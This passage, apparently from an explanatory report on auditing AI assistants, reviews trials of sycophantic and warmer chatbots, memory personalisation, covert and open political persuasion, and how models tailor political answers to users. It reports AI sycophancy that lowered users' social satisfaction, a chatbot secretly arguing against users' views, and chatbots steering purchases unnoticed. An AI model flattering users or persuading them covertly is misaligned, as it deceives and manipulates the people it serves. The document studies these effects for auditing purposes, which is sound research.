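The smaller preference for human advisers appeared early and held steady through all three weeks rather than growing, which suggests that people formed an opinion of their chatbot in the first few conversations and kept it. In contrast, people's sense of being understood by the AI rose slightly over time in both the sycophantic and neutral arms, and faster in the sycophantic one, although the chatbots kept no memory of earlier sessions. The last survey came at the end of the three weeks, so the trial can't show whether any of these differences outlasted the conversations.

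The trial also can't show how far either arm moved from its starting point on the question about advisers, because the first survey asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the participant's own chatbot. If Ruth had ChatGPT in mind at first and later rated an unusually cool neutral version, her score could fall without any change in her attitude to AI. The comparison between arms doesn't have this problem.

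Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Participants felt better understood by other people than by their AI, by 0.56 points in the neutral arm and 0.13 points in the sycophantic arm. A mediation analysis linked this narrower gap to lower social satisfaction, but how understood people felt was not randomly assigned. The analysis of humanlike chatbots in the Replika trial has the same weakness.

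Two short experiments provide more direct evidence on this explanation. In the first, after one sycophantic conversation, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (d = 0.26). The second, with 1,099 people, tested whether a sycophantic AI turns users against the people they complain about, and found no increase in blame after a single conversation.

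Comparing the other arms with the arm without AI cannot isolate the effect of using an assistant. Members of the arm without AI had no tasks between the first survey and the last, and did not take the weekly surveys that recorded preferred advisers and social satisfaction. If the other arms differed on the final survey, the cause could be the AI, spending 12 sessions thinking about one's dilemmas, or answering more questions.

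### Why a preferred style can still have unwanted effects

In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AI styles, unlabelled and in random order, and then chose the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

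This choice can't show whether sycophancy is good or bad for people. Participants made it after three exchanges with each version, based on how the conversations felt. The lower satisfaction with friends and family appeared in a different group of people, over three weeks, and outside the conversations. People choosing a style can't take into account an effect they haven't experienced yet, and once they have, they may blame their friends rather than the chatbot. A company that tested the sycophantic and neutral versions and kept the more popular one would probably keep the one that left people less satisfied with their social lives.

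OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company trusted the users' reactions, but began withdrawing the update within days of releasing it. It had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and it now thinks such ratings can favour agreeable replies.

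First impressions can also fade while attachment grows. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of the model Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They set the warmth with a steering vector, which shifts the model's internal activations by a chosen amount. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

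After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Over the same month, people's sadness at the end of conversations increased faster with the warmer versions. The warm and cold groups did not differ clearly in emotional health (0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, −0.02 to 0.10).

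The warm versions also changed what people believed about AI. By the end of the month, people who used them scored about 5 points higher than people who used the cold versions on the belief that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, Kirk and colleagues found no clear difference a month later.

The moderately warm version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. An auditor who tested only the coldest and warmest of the five versions would therefore have underestimated the effects of moderate warmth. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little warmer than the middle version.

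### Five days of relationship advice

Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the model could draw on a person's earlier conversations. People noticed the memory, but it had little effect on most outcomes. *Tailored to you* reports a trial by Google DeepMind researchers that focused on personalisation. On five consecutive days, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing their relationships with a chatbot and then answered questions about it. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five sessions and passed at least one of two attention checks.

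The researchers randomly assigned participants to three arms. In the control arm, the chatbot started afresh each day. In the memory arm, it received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. In the survey arm, it received a summary of a long questionnaire about the person's background, personality, values and recent life events. Everyone had filled in that questionnaire before the trial, so the arms differed only in whether the chatbot could use the answers.

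Several measures rose with each session. The figures below are for the control arm, which the statistical model uses as its reference:

| Daily measure | Average change per session | d |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | 0.19 |
| Competence of the chatbot | +0.14 | 0.15 |
| Usefulness of the chatbot | +0.14 | 0.12 |
| How intimate or deep the conversation felt | +0.11 | 0.12 |
| Willingness to act on that day's advice | +0.08 | 0.08 |
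| Personal disclosures, as counted by a language model | +0.16 | 0.13 |
| Appropriateness of the chatbot's behaviour | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The personalised arms changed at similar rates, with two exceptions. Disclosures rose faster in the memory arm, by about 0.25 per session, and willingness to act on advice rose faster in the survey arm. After the trial, participants as a whole were also more accepting than before of people seeking advice, emotional care and friendship from AI. Acceptance of sharing intimate information with AI rose the most.

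These values of d are not comparable with those in the sycophancy trial. The DeepMind researchers divide by the residual SD, which measures how much a person's answers vary from day to day around her own trend and is about 0.8 points for closeness. If the arms were equal in size, the reported standard errors imply that people's average closeness ratings had an SD of about 1.7 points. The rise of 0.15 points would then have a d of about 0.09 instead of 0.19 by the definition that Ibrahim and colleagues use for repeated measures. That rise is the change per session, so the total from the first session to the fifth is 0.6 points, or about 0.35 SD by the same definition.

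### What personalisation changed

The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of 0.30 SD, their smallest effect of interest, and found few differences between arms. Personalisation did not clearly affect closeness, regret about sharing information, or how many impossible suggestions people accepted from an AI in a test of creative uses for a paperclip. Only one difference in the preregistered outcomes remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Relative to their comfort with the chatbot, people in the survey arm ended 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts for advice than people in the control arm.

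According to the paper, this result means that comfort with human advisers fell in the other two arms but not in the survey arm. The reported analysis doesn't establish that fall. It compares comfort with the chatbot and comfort with people after the trial, adjusting for earlier answers, so a rise in comfort with the chatbot could produce the same result. Also, as in the sycophancy trial, participants were first asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT and later about the one they had just used for five days.

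Exploratory analyses, which the researchers did not correct for multiple tests, found other differences. After the first session, people in both personalised arms were less willing than the control arm to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points in the memory arm and 0.39 in the survey arm. After the trial, they were also less inclined to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable.

The first-session result shows how hard it is to change only one property. On the first day, the memory arm's chatbot had no memories to use, but its instructions already differed from the control arm's because the researchers had given both personalised arms a long set of rules on how to personalise. The published versions of those instructions also include directions to match the user's tone and avoid catastrophising language, which the published control instructions lack. These differences may have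 made people less willing to take the advice. To isolate the effect of memory, auditors could give every arm the same instructions and leave the space for the summary empty in the control arm.

### Change common to all arms

*Tailored to you* attributes the changes seen in all three arms to repeated exposure to the AI. But everyone in the trial also thought about their relationships and answered a survey every day. Any of these could have made people more open about themselves or more accepting of AI, and comparing the arms can't separate their effects because every arm included all of them.

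The topics also changed from day to day. The paper numbers them 1 to 5, starting with what makes a healthy relationship. In the fourth, participants recall being hurt, and in the fifth they plan a difficult conversation. If everyone took the topics in that order, the later conversations would probably have seemed deeper and contained more disclosures even if nobody had grown more trusting. Giving each participant the topics in a random order would avoid this.

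Ratings of appropriateness stayed flat, so participants were not just rating everything higher as the week went on. The analysis follows the same people throughout, so dropout can't explain the rises. But dropout may have exaggerated them if the roughly 10% who left after starting had not grown to like the chatbot.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows how much the topic of conversation can matter. They randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or UK policy with the AI. The emotional group was more comfortable sharing personal information than the policy group, by 4 points after one week and 9 points after four weeks. The researchers could not have measured the topic's effect if everyone had discussed emotional matters.

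The most useful addition to the five-day trial would be an arm in which people write about the same topics without AI and answer the same daily questions. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison within a single session. One group wrote for about a minute on each of twelve topics, such as gratitude or guilt, while another discussed three of them with a chatbot for about five minutes each. People were happier after talking to the chatbot than after writing, especially on negative topics. The two groups' writing was similar in length and tone before the chatbot replied, which suggests that its replies caused the difference. The comparison was imperfect because the writers rated their happiness twelve times and the chatbot users only three.

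A writing arm would isolate the AI, but it would not separate the topic from the survey. Two more arms would do that. The results below are invented, for a 100-point question about whether it is acceptable to share intimate information with AI:

| Arm | Talks to AI | Reflects on relationships | Answers daily questions | Rise over five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |
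| Writing | No | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Questions only | No | No | Yes | 4 |
| First and last surveys only | No | No | No | 3 |

effect of the AI = 10 − 6 = 4

effect of the topic = 6 − 4 = 2

effect of the daily questions = 4 − 3 = 1

The remaining 3 points would have other causes, such as news about AI or the first survey. This calculation assumes that the effects add up. The 28-day ChatGPT trial suggests that they may not, because participants became more willing to confide in a chatbot after personal or open-ended conversations but not after impersonal ones. Auditors could check this by adding an arm in which participants discuss an impersonal topic with the chatbot.

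People in the writing arm can't say how close they feel to a chatbot they have never used. For such measures, auditors could randomly assign some participants to talk to the chatbot on the first and last days and write on the three days in between. If these participants felt as close to it on the last day as daily users did, the three extra conversations had not increased closeness.

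## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Flattery and memory change how an assistant treats its users. Whoever controls an assistant could also give it an opinion to spread without telling the people who use it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how far this would move them. The preregistered field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three arms:

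| Arm | Chatbot | Shift in attitude | Shift on a yes-or-no policy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion | Custom-built; argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| Open persuasion | Unmodified, followed by one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |
| Comparison | Unmodified | – | – |

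On Ruth's career scale, where answers have an SD of 20 points, shifts of this size would be 0.7 points for the hidden arguments and 7.2 points for the open conversation. The open conversation's effect was about 11 times that of eight weeks of hidden arguments when measured in SDs, and about 21 times when measured in percentage points. Rounding may explain part of the difference between these ratios, since a reported 1 point could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

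The comparison arm matters more here than in most trials because the hidden chatbot always argued against a person's starting view. Regression to the mean also moves answers away from that view, and without the comparison arm the researchers could have mistaken this shift for persuasion.

A trial of this size cannot precisely measure an effect of 0.034 SD. If the arms were equal, with about 1,053 people each, and starting attitudes correlated with final ones at 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.10 SD. The hidden arguments could then have had no effect, or nearly three times the estimated one. Under the same assumptions, the interval for the open conversation would run from 0.30 to 0.42 SD, so its effect was clearly larger.

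### One conversation, and a month later

A shift of 0.36 SD is in line with earlier experiments in which people had a single political conversation with a chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest of these, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. They could leave after two turns, but they averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

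People who had a persuasive conversation with the model ended 9.4 points closer to its side than people who had none. If ratings had an SD of 25 to 30 points, that would be 0.31 to 0.38 SD. Among people who initially disagreed with the model, the shift was 15.2 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it talked with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written.

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again a month after the first of their three studies. They found that 36% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained for one set of conversations and 42% for another.

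Other researchers tried the same thing during election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, voters explained their preferences in writing, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and used their explanations. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*, Trump supporters moved almost 4 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved more than 2 points toward Trump. The same method produced larger shifts in other votes, about 10 points in Canada and Poland and 10 to 14 points on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics.

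In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a senior author of both the UK and the election research, says that about one in 25 participants in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland changed how they intended to vote. In the United States, a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month. Rand puts the British figure at around half, somewhat above the 36 to 42% in the paper.

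This fading affects how we should compare the hidden arguments' 0.034 SD with the open conversation's 0.36 SD. Someone in the hidden arm may have read an argument in the second week and had six weeks to forget it. If the researchers measured attitudes soon after the open conversation, as survey experiments usually do, its effect had little time to fade. With 36 to 42% remaining after a month, that effect would shrink to 0.13 to 0.15 SD, about four times the effect of the hidden arguments instead of eleven.

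### Why hidden arguments may have moved people so little

An average of 0.034 SD could mean that most people discussed the policy with the chatbot and its arguments hardly moved them. It could also mean that few people ever mentioned the policy, but those who did moved a lot. If the topic came up for one participant in ten and nobody else changed, the average shift among those who discussed it was:

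0.034 ÷ 0.1 = 0.34 SD

That is almost as large as the effect of the open conversation. An auditor would draw opposite conclusions from the two cases, because hidden arguments are weak in the first and strong but rarely encountered in the second.

Auditors with conversation logs could tell these cases apart by comparing everyone who raised the policy at least once in the hidden arm with everyone who did so in the comparison arm. This would be fair because the hidden chatbot argued only after the topic came up, so it could not have affected whether someone raised it the first time. Comparing people who raised it often would be unfair, since the chatbot's first argument might have discouraged some people from raising it again. The first comparison would still be imprecise. With a tenth of each arm, or about 105 people, the interval around 0.34 SD would run from roughly 0.15 to 0.53 on the same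 assumptions as before.

A hidden persuader also has less room to argue. In one survey experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the chatbot wrote a median of 614 words, while the participant wrote 68. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded best when they made many factual claims. The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, and the most persuasive conditions averaged 22. An assistant that put 22 claims about a tariff into an answer about grocery prices would be easy to catch.

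Secrecy probably isn't why the hidden arguments were weak. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its effect, although the interval included a reduction of up to 6 points. Forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoned argument reduced the effect by about 7 points. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent does reduce persuasion on UK policy issues. On that evidence, hiding the intent should help the persuader.

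A chatbot's hidden influence can also be strong when people consult it about the choice it is steering. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose a book using either a chatbot or a search engine, each of which promoted certain titles. Among chatbot users, 61.2% chose a promoted book, compared with 22.4% of search engine users. Most participants did not notice the steering. However, choosing a book is quick and requires no commitment, so the result may not apply to political opinions people already hold.

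The eight-week experiment changed secrecy, the amount of argument and the focus of the conversation at the same time. To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers could add an arm in which people have one long conversation about the policy with a chatbot that hides its aim.

### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an earlier paper Kalla co-wrote, distinguishes receiving a message from accepting it. Survey experiments pay people to receive the message, so they measure only acceptance.

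Hackenburg and colleagues share this doubt about their own results and consider it unclear whether people will keep up demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. A more persuasive model would not by itself get anyone's attention. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than elite debaters on UK policy issues, but the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

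Evidence from campaigns supports the argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that when one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to canvass by text message, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Even if every one of them had moved by 0.36 SD, the average shift among all the targeted voters would have been:

0.017 × 0.36 = 0.006 SD

The survey experiments are therefore a poor forecast of what a campaign can achieve by contacting strangers. The hidden arguments had an average effect of 0.034 SD, more than five times that of such a campaign, because they reached people through an assistant they were already using. Open persuasion would have the larger average effect only if more than about 9% of people agreed to the conversation (0.034 ÷ 0.36).

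Many people also start political conversations with AI assistants themselves. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which 8 to 40% of US adults, depending on the question, had used AI for information about elections. An assistant with a hidden aim could argue at length in reply to these users.

The experiment also covered only one economic policy. Someone who mentions a policy twice in eight weeks gives a hidden persuader two chances to argue about it. Ruth discusses the senior post on most days, so an assistant with a concealed preference for her moving to the city would have dozens of chances. It is uncertain whether more chances would produce a larger effect. In the three-week sycophancy trial, preferences shifted early and then stayed level. Beliefs about AI consciousness, however, changed after a month with a warmer chatbot but not clearly after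 a single conversation.

### An assistant that agrees with its user

Kalla's hidden chatbot opposed its users' views, but ordinary assistants often lean toward them. In a study described in the CITP post, 160 US ChatGPT users asked the same election questions in their own accounts just before the 2026 midterms, with memory on and off. With memory on, the answers shifted 0.10 SD toward the user's party. The SD is the spread of slant across ChatGPT's answers, so this result doesn't measure how far users' opinions moved.

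People resist an assistant less when it agrees with them, and they may consult it more often, but those who already hold a strong view have little room to move further up the scale. The experiments conflict on whether agreement strengthens political views. In the US election experiment, talking to a chatbot that supported a person's own candidate strengthened their preference. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people, in which researchers told GPT-4 either to strengthen or to weaken participants' views, and it only succeeded in weakening them.

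Auditors who looked only at the average opinion could miss the effect of an assistant that agrees with its users. Suppose it moves 500 supporters of a tariff 2 points further in favour and 500 opponents 2 points further against. The average does not change, although everyone has become more extreme. To detect this, auditors would have to score how far each person moved toward or away from their own side, then compare the scores with those of a randomly assigned comparison group. Without that group, regression to the mean could hide the effect.

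### Accumulation against decay

Most people who use an assistant will use it for longer than eight weeks. A year contains 6.5 periods of eight weeks, so if every period has the same effect and nothing fades, the total is:

6.5 × 0.034 = 0.22 SD

That would be 4.4 points on Ruth's scale, about 60% of the effect of the open conversation. It would also be about 30 times the average yearly shift of 0.007 SD extrapolated earlier for a settled value. If the true effect were at the upper end of the interval calculated above, the total would be about 0.6 SD.

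The follow-ups to the one-conversation experiments suggest that much of each shift would fade. Suppose 40% remains after four weeks. A single follow-up cannot show what happens next, because the remaining 40% might last for good or might keep shrinking at the same rate. Let *u* be the shift that each four-week period adds. By week 8, the first period's shift has fallen to 0.4*u* and the second is still fresh, so:

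*u* + 0.4*u* = 0.034, which gives *u* = 0.024 SD

If the remaining 40% of each period's effect lasts, the total after 13 periods is *u* + 12 × 0.4*u*, or 0.14 SD. If it keeps shrinking at the same rate, the total levels off at *u* ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 0.04 SD, because the amount that fades each period soon equals the amount added.

| What happens to each shift | Week 8 | Week 24 | Week 52 | Week 16, if the arguments stop at week 8 |
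|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades | 0.034 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.034 |
| It falls to 40% in four weeks, then lasts | 0.034 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.019 |
| It falls to 40% every four weeks | 0.034 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

All three assumptions are consistent with a shift of 0.034 SD at week 8, so an auditor cannot use that result to determine whether a year of hidden persuasion would have a modest effect or almost none. Stopping the arguments and questioning people again eight weeks later could not reliably distinguish the assumptions in a trial this size, because their predictions for that date differ by less than 0.03 SD and the margin of error would be about 0.06 SD.

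Continuing for a year would be more informative. The predictions of 0.22 and 0.04 SD are 0.18 SD apart, which is three times the margin of error if few people drop out. The middle prediction of 0.14 SD would be harder to distinguish from 0.22. Researchers could combine the two tests by randomly assigning people to a year of hidden arguments, eight weeks of them followed by an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot throughout.

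The calculations assume that each period adds the same amount, but a year-long trial could show otherwise. The chatbot might run out of new arguments, or people might notice that it always takes the other side. Or people might come to trust it more and give its arguments more weight. Measuring attitudes every eight weeks would show whether the gap between the arms was widening, levelling off or closing.

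The fading rate may be wrong for hidden persuasion too, because it comes from single open conversations. Someone who reads one argument a week for two months may remember the arguments better than someone who hears them all in nine minutes, or may barely notice them. Researchers could study accumulation with fewer participants by using open conversations, which have larger effects. They could randomly assign people to have one conversation or one every month, and question both groups several times after the last conversation. This would show whether repeated persuasion builds up when people are paying attention, but researchers would still need a separate test for arguments scattered through conversations about something else.

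## Comparing users of different assistants

Auditors can also compare people who use ChatGPT with people who use Claude, Gemini or Grok, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI or any company to build a special version of its product. They could question 1,000 users of each assistant in January and again in July, then compare how far each group's answers had moved. As in the 28-day ChatGPT trial, the comparison could not detect an effect that all the assistants share.

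The main flaw in this comparison is that people choose assistants that suit them, so the groups differ before the study begins and may already be changing in different ways.

### Who chooses which assistant

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 44% of men and 44% of women said they used ChatGPT, while 11% of men and 4% of women said they used Grok (Pew Research Center, *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini*, 2026). If the population has equal numbers of men and women, about 73% of Grok's users are men, compared with half of ChatGPT's. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to AI, men come to value achievement 3 points more over six months and women don't change. The average achievement score would rise more among Grok's users (2.2 points) than among ChatGPT's (1.5 points).

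Auditors can record users' gender and age and adjust for them, but political leanings are harder to deal with. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to use a chatbot (49% and 50%). However, the parties increasingly disagree about the companies that make them. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. If people avoid companies they distrust, the users of different assistants will also differ politically.

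Adjusting for January answers won't solve this, just as it didn't in the example of job loss. A man who is becoming more conservative may try Grok for that reason, and he would have moved further right by July whichever assistant he chose.

The mix of people using an assistant can also change during the study. According to Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not*, active use of Grok rose by 3 percentage points among AI users earning under $50,000 and fell by 7 points among those earning over $100,000. Auditors who surveyed a new sample of Grok users in July could mistake this turnover for drift. They need to follow the original participants, including those who have switched to another assistant.

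### What assistants tell different users

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) measured how six companies' models treat people with different politics. The audit used 7,500 scripted conversations, and within each topic only the simulated user's political identity varied. On abortion, the user revealed a position over seven messages, asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and identity, including a version in which the user revealed no political identity.

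Two language models scored the answers from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They counted an answer as a refusal if it described both sides without endorsing a view.

| Model | Abortion answers refused | Average positions across user identities, when it took one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
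| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and leaned toward the user's side, though its average position for strong conservatives was near the middle. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Grok's positions were restrictive on average, and most restrictive for strong conservatives. Most models refused so often that some of these averages are based on few answers, and Claude's estimates use only 65.

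All six models adapted to the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their caution about abortion was not because they were unable to agree with users. On climate change, four of them gave sceptics almost the same answers as everyone else. Gemma refused to take a position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Grok's answers scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.8 when the user was a strong sceptic. Every model condemned Nazism, including when the user sympathised with it.

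Auditors therefore can't infer what an assistant has told a user just from knowing which assistant she uses. On abortion, strong conservatives would get very different positions from GPT-5.5 (4.8) and DeepSeek (0.1), while strong liberals would get a permissive answer from either. A trial comparing these two assistants might find an effect only among conservatives, so auditors should plan to analyse users separately by their starting views.

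Auditors shouldn't assume that a refusal means the user had no exposure. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda also scored the replies that came before the direct question. DeepSeek's last replies before that question averaged 2.9 with strong conservatives and 6.9 with strong liberals, even though the model later refused most direct questions.

The audit had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether any of these answers change people's views. It also tested the models through developers' programming interfaces or on local computers, while the apps that most people use may add instructions, filters and memories of earlier conversations. Google's entry was Gemma, a model that anyone can download, not the Gemini app.

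### How Grok changed between releases

Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user had pressed it twice. It then gave one to 56% of strong liberals and 68% of moderate liberals, but to far fewer conservatives. It accommodated both sides, with average positions of 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives.

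Grok 4.3 answered conservatives more often and still accommodated them. Its positions averaged 3.6 for moderate conservatives and 0.8 for strong ones. It no longer accommodated liberals, who got positions of 3.9 to 4.7. But when Timoneda counted every refusal as a neutral 5, the overall averages for the two releases were 5.10 and 4.72, so an auditor tracking only that average would have noticed little change.

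This comparison was not preregistered. It used one language model as judge, so its score for strong conservatives differs slightly from the one in the table. It compares two models and doesn't show what typical Grok users experienced in February and July, because xAI had released Grok 4 in 2025. Even so, someone who used "Grok" throughout a long study could have received quite different treatment at the start and the end.

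The same problem affects political quizzes, which assign a chatbot a single position. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used them to test seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably in response to shifts in Washington politics. The others may have been stable, but a quiz could miss it if they had started answering or agreeing with different users.

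### Seven models told to persuade

A second way to compare assistants is to measure how strongly they can influence people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people in August and November 2025. They randomly assigned participants to a placebo or to a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them. In the first experiment, some participants watched a campaign-style video instead. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for immigrants without legal status.

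In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both issues, raising the share of people on its side by 22.4 percentage points on immigration and 15.9 on the minimum wage. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second (20.9 and 14.1). GPT-4.1 (19.0 and 11.7) and Grok 4 (18.8 and 12.7) had similar, smaller effects. The immigration video moved people by 13.5 points.

The second experiment tested newer models, which argued against each person's starting view. Some had only a plain instruction to persuade, and others had an instruction to do so with facts and evidence:

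| Model | Overall effect (standard error) | Plain instruction | Facts-and-evidence instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 points (5.1) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 points (2.9) | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 points (4.2) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 points (3.0) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The standard errors are large because they allow for differences between issues and between directions of argument. The gap between the first and last assistants is clearer within one issue. On the minimum wage, Claude moved people by 16.7 points and Grok by 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4.

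However, the order depends on the instruction. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain instruction and the least persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. Chance may have contributed, but GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive with that instruction in the first experiment, falling from 17.1 to 12.7 points. So who writes a model's instructions can matter as much as which company built it.

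### Why the ranking does not predict ordinary drift

In these experiments, the models argued for their assigned side in all but one conversation, whereas in ordinary use an assistant may decline to take a side. How well a model argues when told to is separate from how often it argues unprompted, and for which side. Claude models were the most persuasive under instruction, but the Claude model in Timoneda's audit refused 92% of the time on abortion. Grok was the least persuasive overall, yet it gave one-sided answers on climate change to people who were already sceptical. The two studies used different models and topics, so their results can't be combined into a new ranking.

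Political conversations are also rare. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* puts them at about half a percent of US conversations with Claude and finds that only 3% of those end in advice or a recommendation. Someone who had 1,000 conversations in six months at these rates would have five about politics. The expected number ending in political advice would be:

1,000 × 0.005 × 0.03 = 0.15

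Some people talk about politics far more than this, and an explanation can change a person's mind without containing advice. But most of what could change Ruth's values over six months would come up in conversations about work, money or family, where no one has instructed the assistant to persuade her. The experiments also measured attitudes immediately after the conversation, before the effect could fade.

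*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) randomly assigned people to research political topics with Claude, GPT-4, Mistral or an internet search. Random assignment avoids self-selection, and the assistants weren't told to persuade, which is closer to ordinary use. But a short research task can't show the effects of months of use.

### Free subscriptions assigned at random

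To compare assistants over months, auditors could offer people a free subscription and randomly assign which assistant they get. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used a similar design on social media in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigning active US users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, and the researchers could measure this without taking anyone off the platform.

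A subscription is easier to ignore than a feed. Suppose auditors offer half of their participants assistant A and half assistant B. By July, the people offered A value achievement 0.05 SD more than the people offered B. Of all participants, 60% use whichever assistant they are offered. The other 40% use the same assistant regardless of the offer, so the draw makes no difference to them:

0.6 × effect + 0.4 × 0 = 0.05

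effect = 0.05 ÷ 0.6 = 0.083 SD

Researchers call the 60% "compliers". The two groups would differ by 1 point on Ruth's career scale, and the effect of using A instead of B would be about 1.7 points among compliers.

Like the earlier correction for contamination, this calculation assumes that assignment affects answers only through use. That assumption could fail if one subscription is much more valuable and gratitude for it affects people's answers. The calculation also assumes that nobody responds to an offer of one assistant by choosing the other, and that dropout doesn't make the two groups differ.

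Auditors also have to define compliance carefully. Suppose instead that 60% of each group used the assistant they were offered and the other 40% used its rival. Assistant A would then have been used by 60% of the group offered it and 40% of the other group. The offer would have changed which assistant was used by only 20% of participants, so the same 0.05 SD difference between the groups would imply an effect of 0.25 SD among them.

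The 0.083 SD figure also excludes people who won't switch assistants. For example, someone whose assistant remembers a year of conversations about her marriage may be unwilling to switch, and she may also be among the users it has influenced most.

Like contamination, non-compliance increases the number of people needed. If January and July answers correlate at 0.7, auditors need about 3,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD. If everyone complied and the difference were 0.083 SD, about 1,150 in each group would be enough.

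### People who use several assistants

Many people use more than one assistant. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 49% of adults use any chatbot, and the shares using each of seven named chatbots add up to 116%, or about 2.4 chatbots per user. The question asked which ones people ever use, so much of this use may be occasional.

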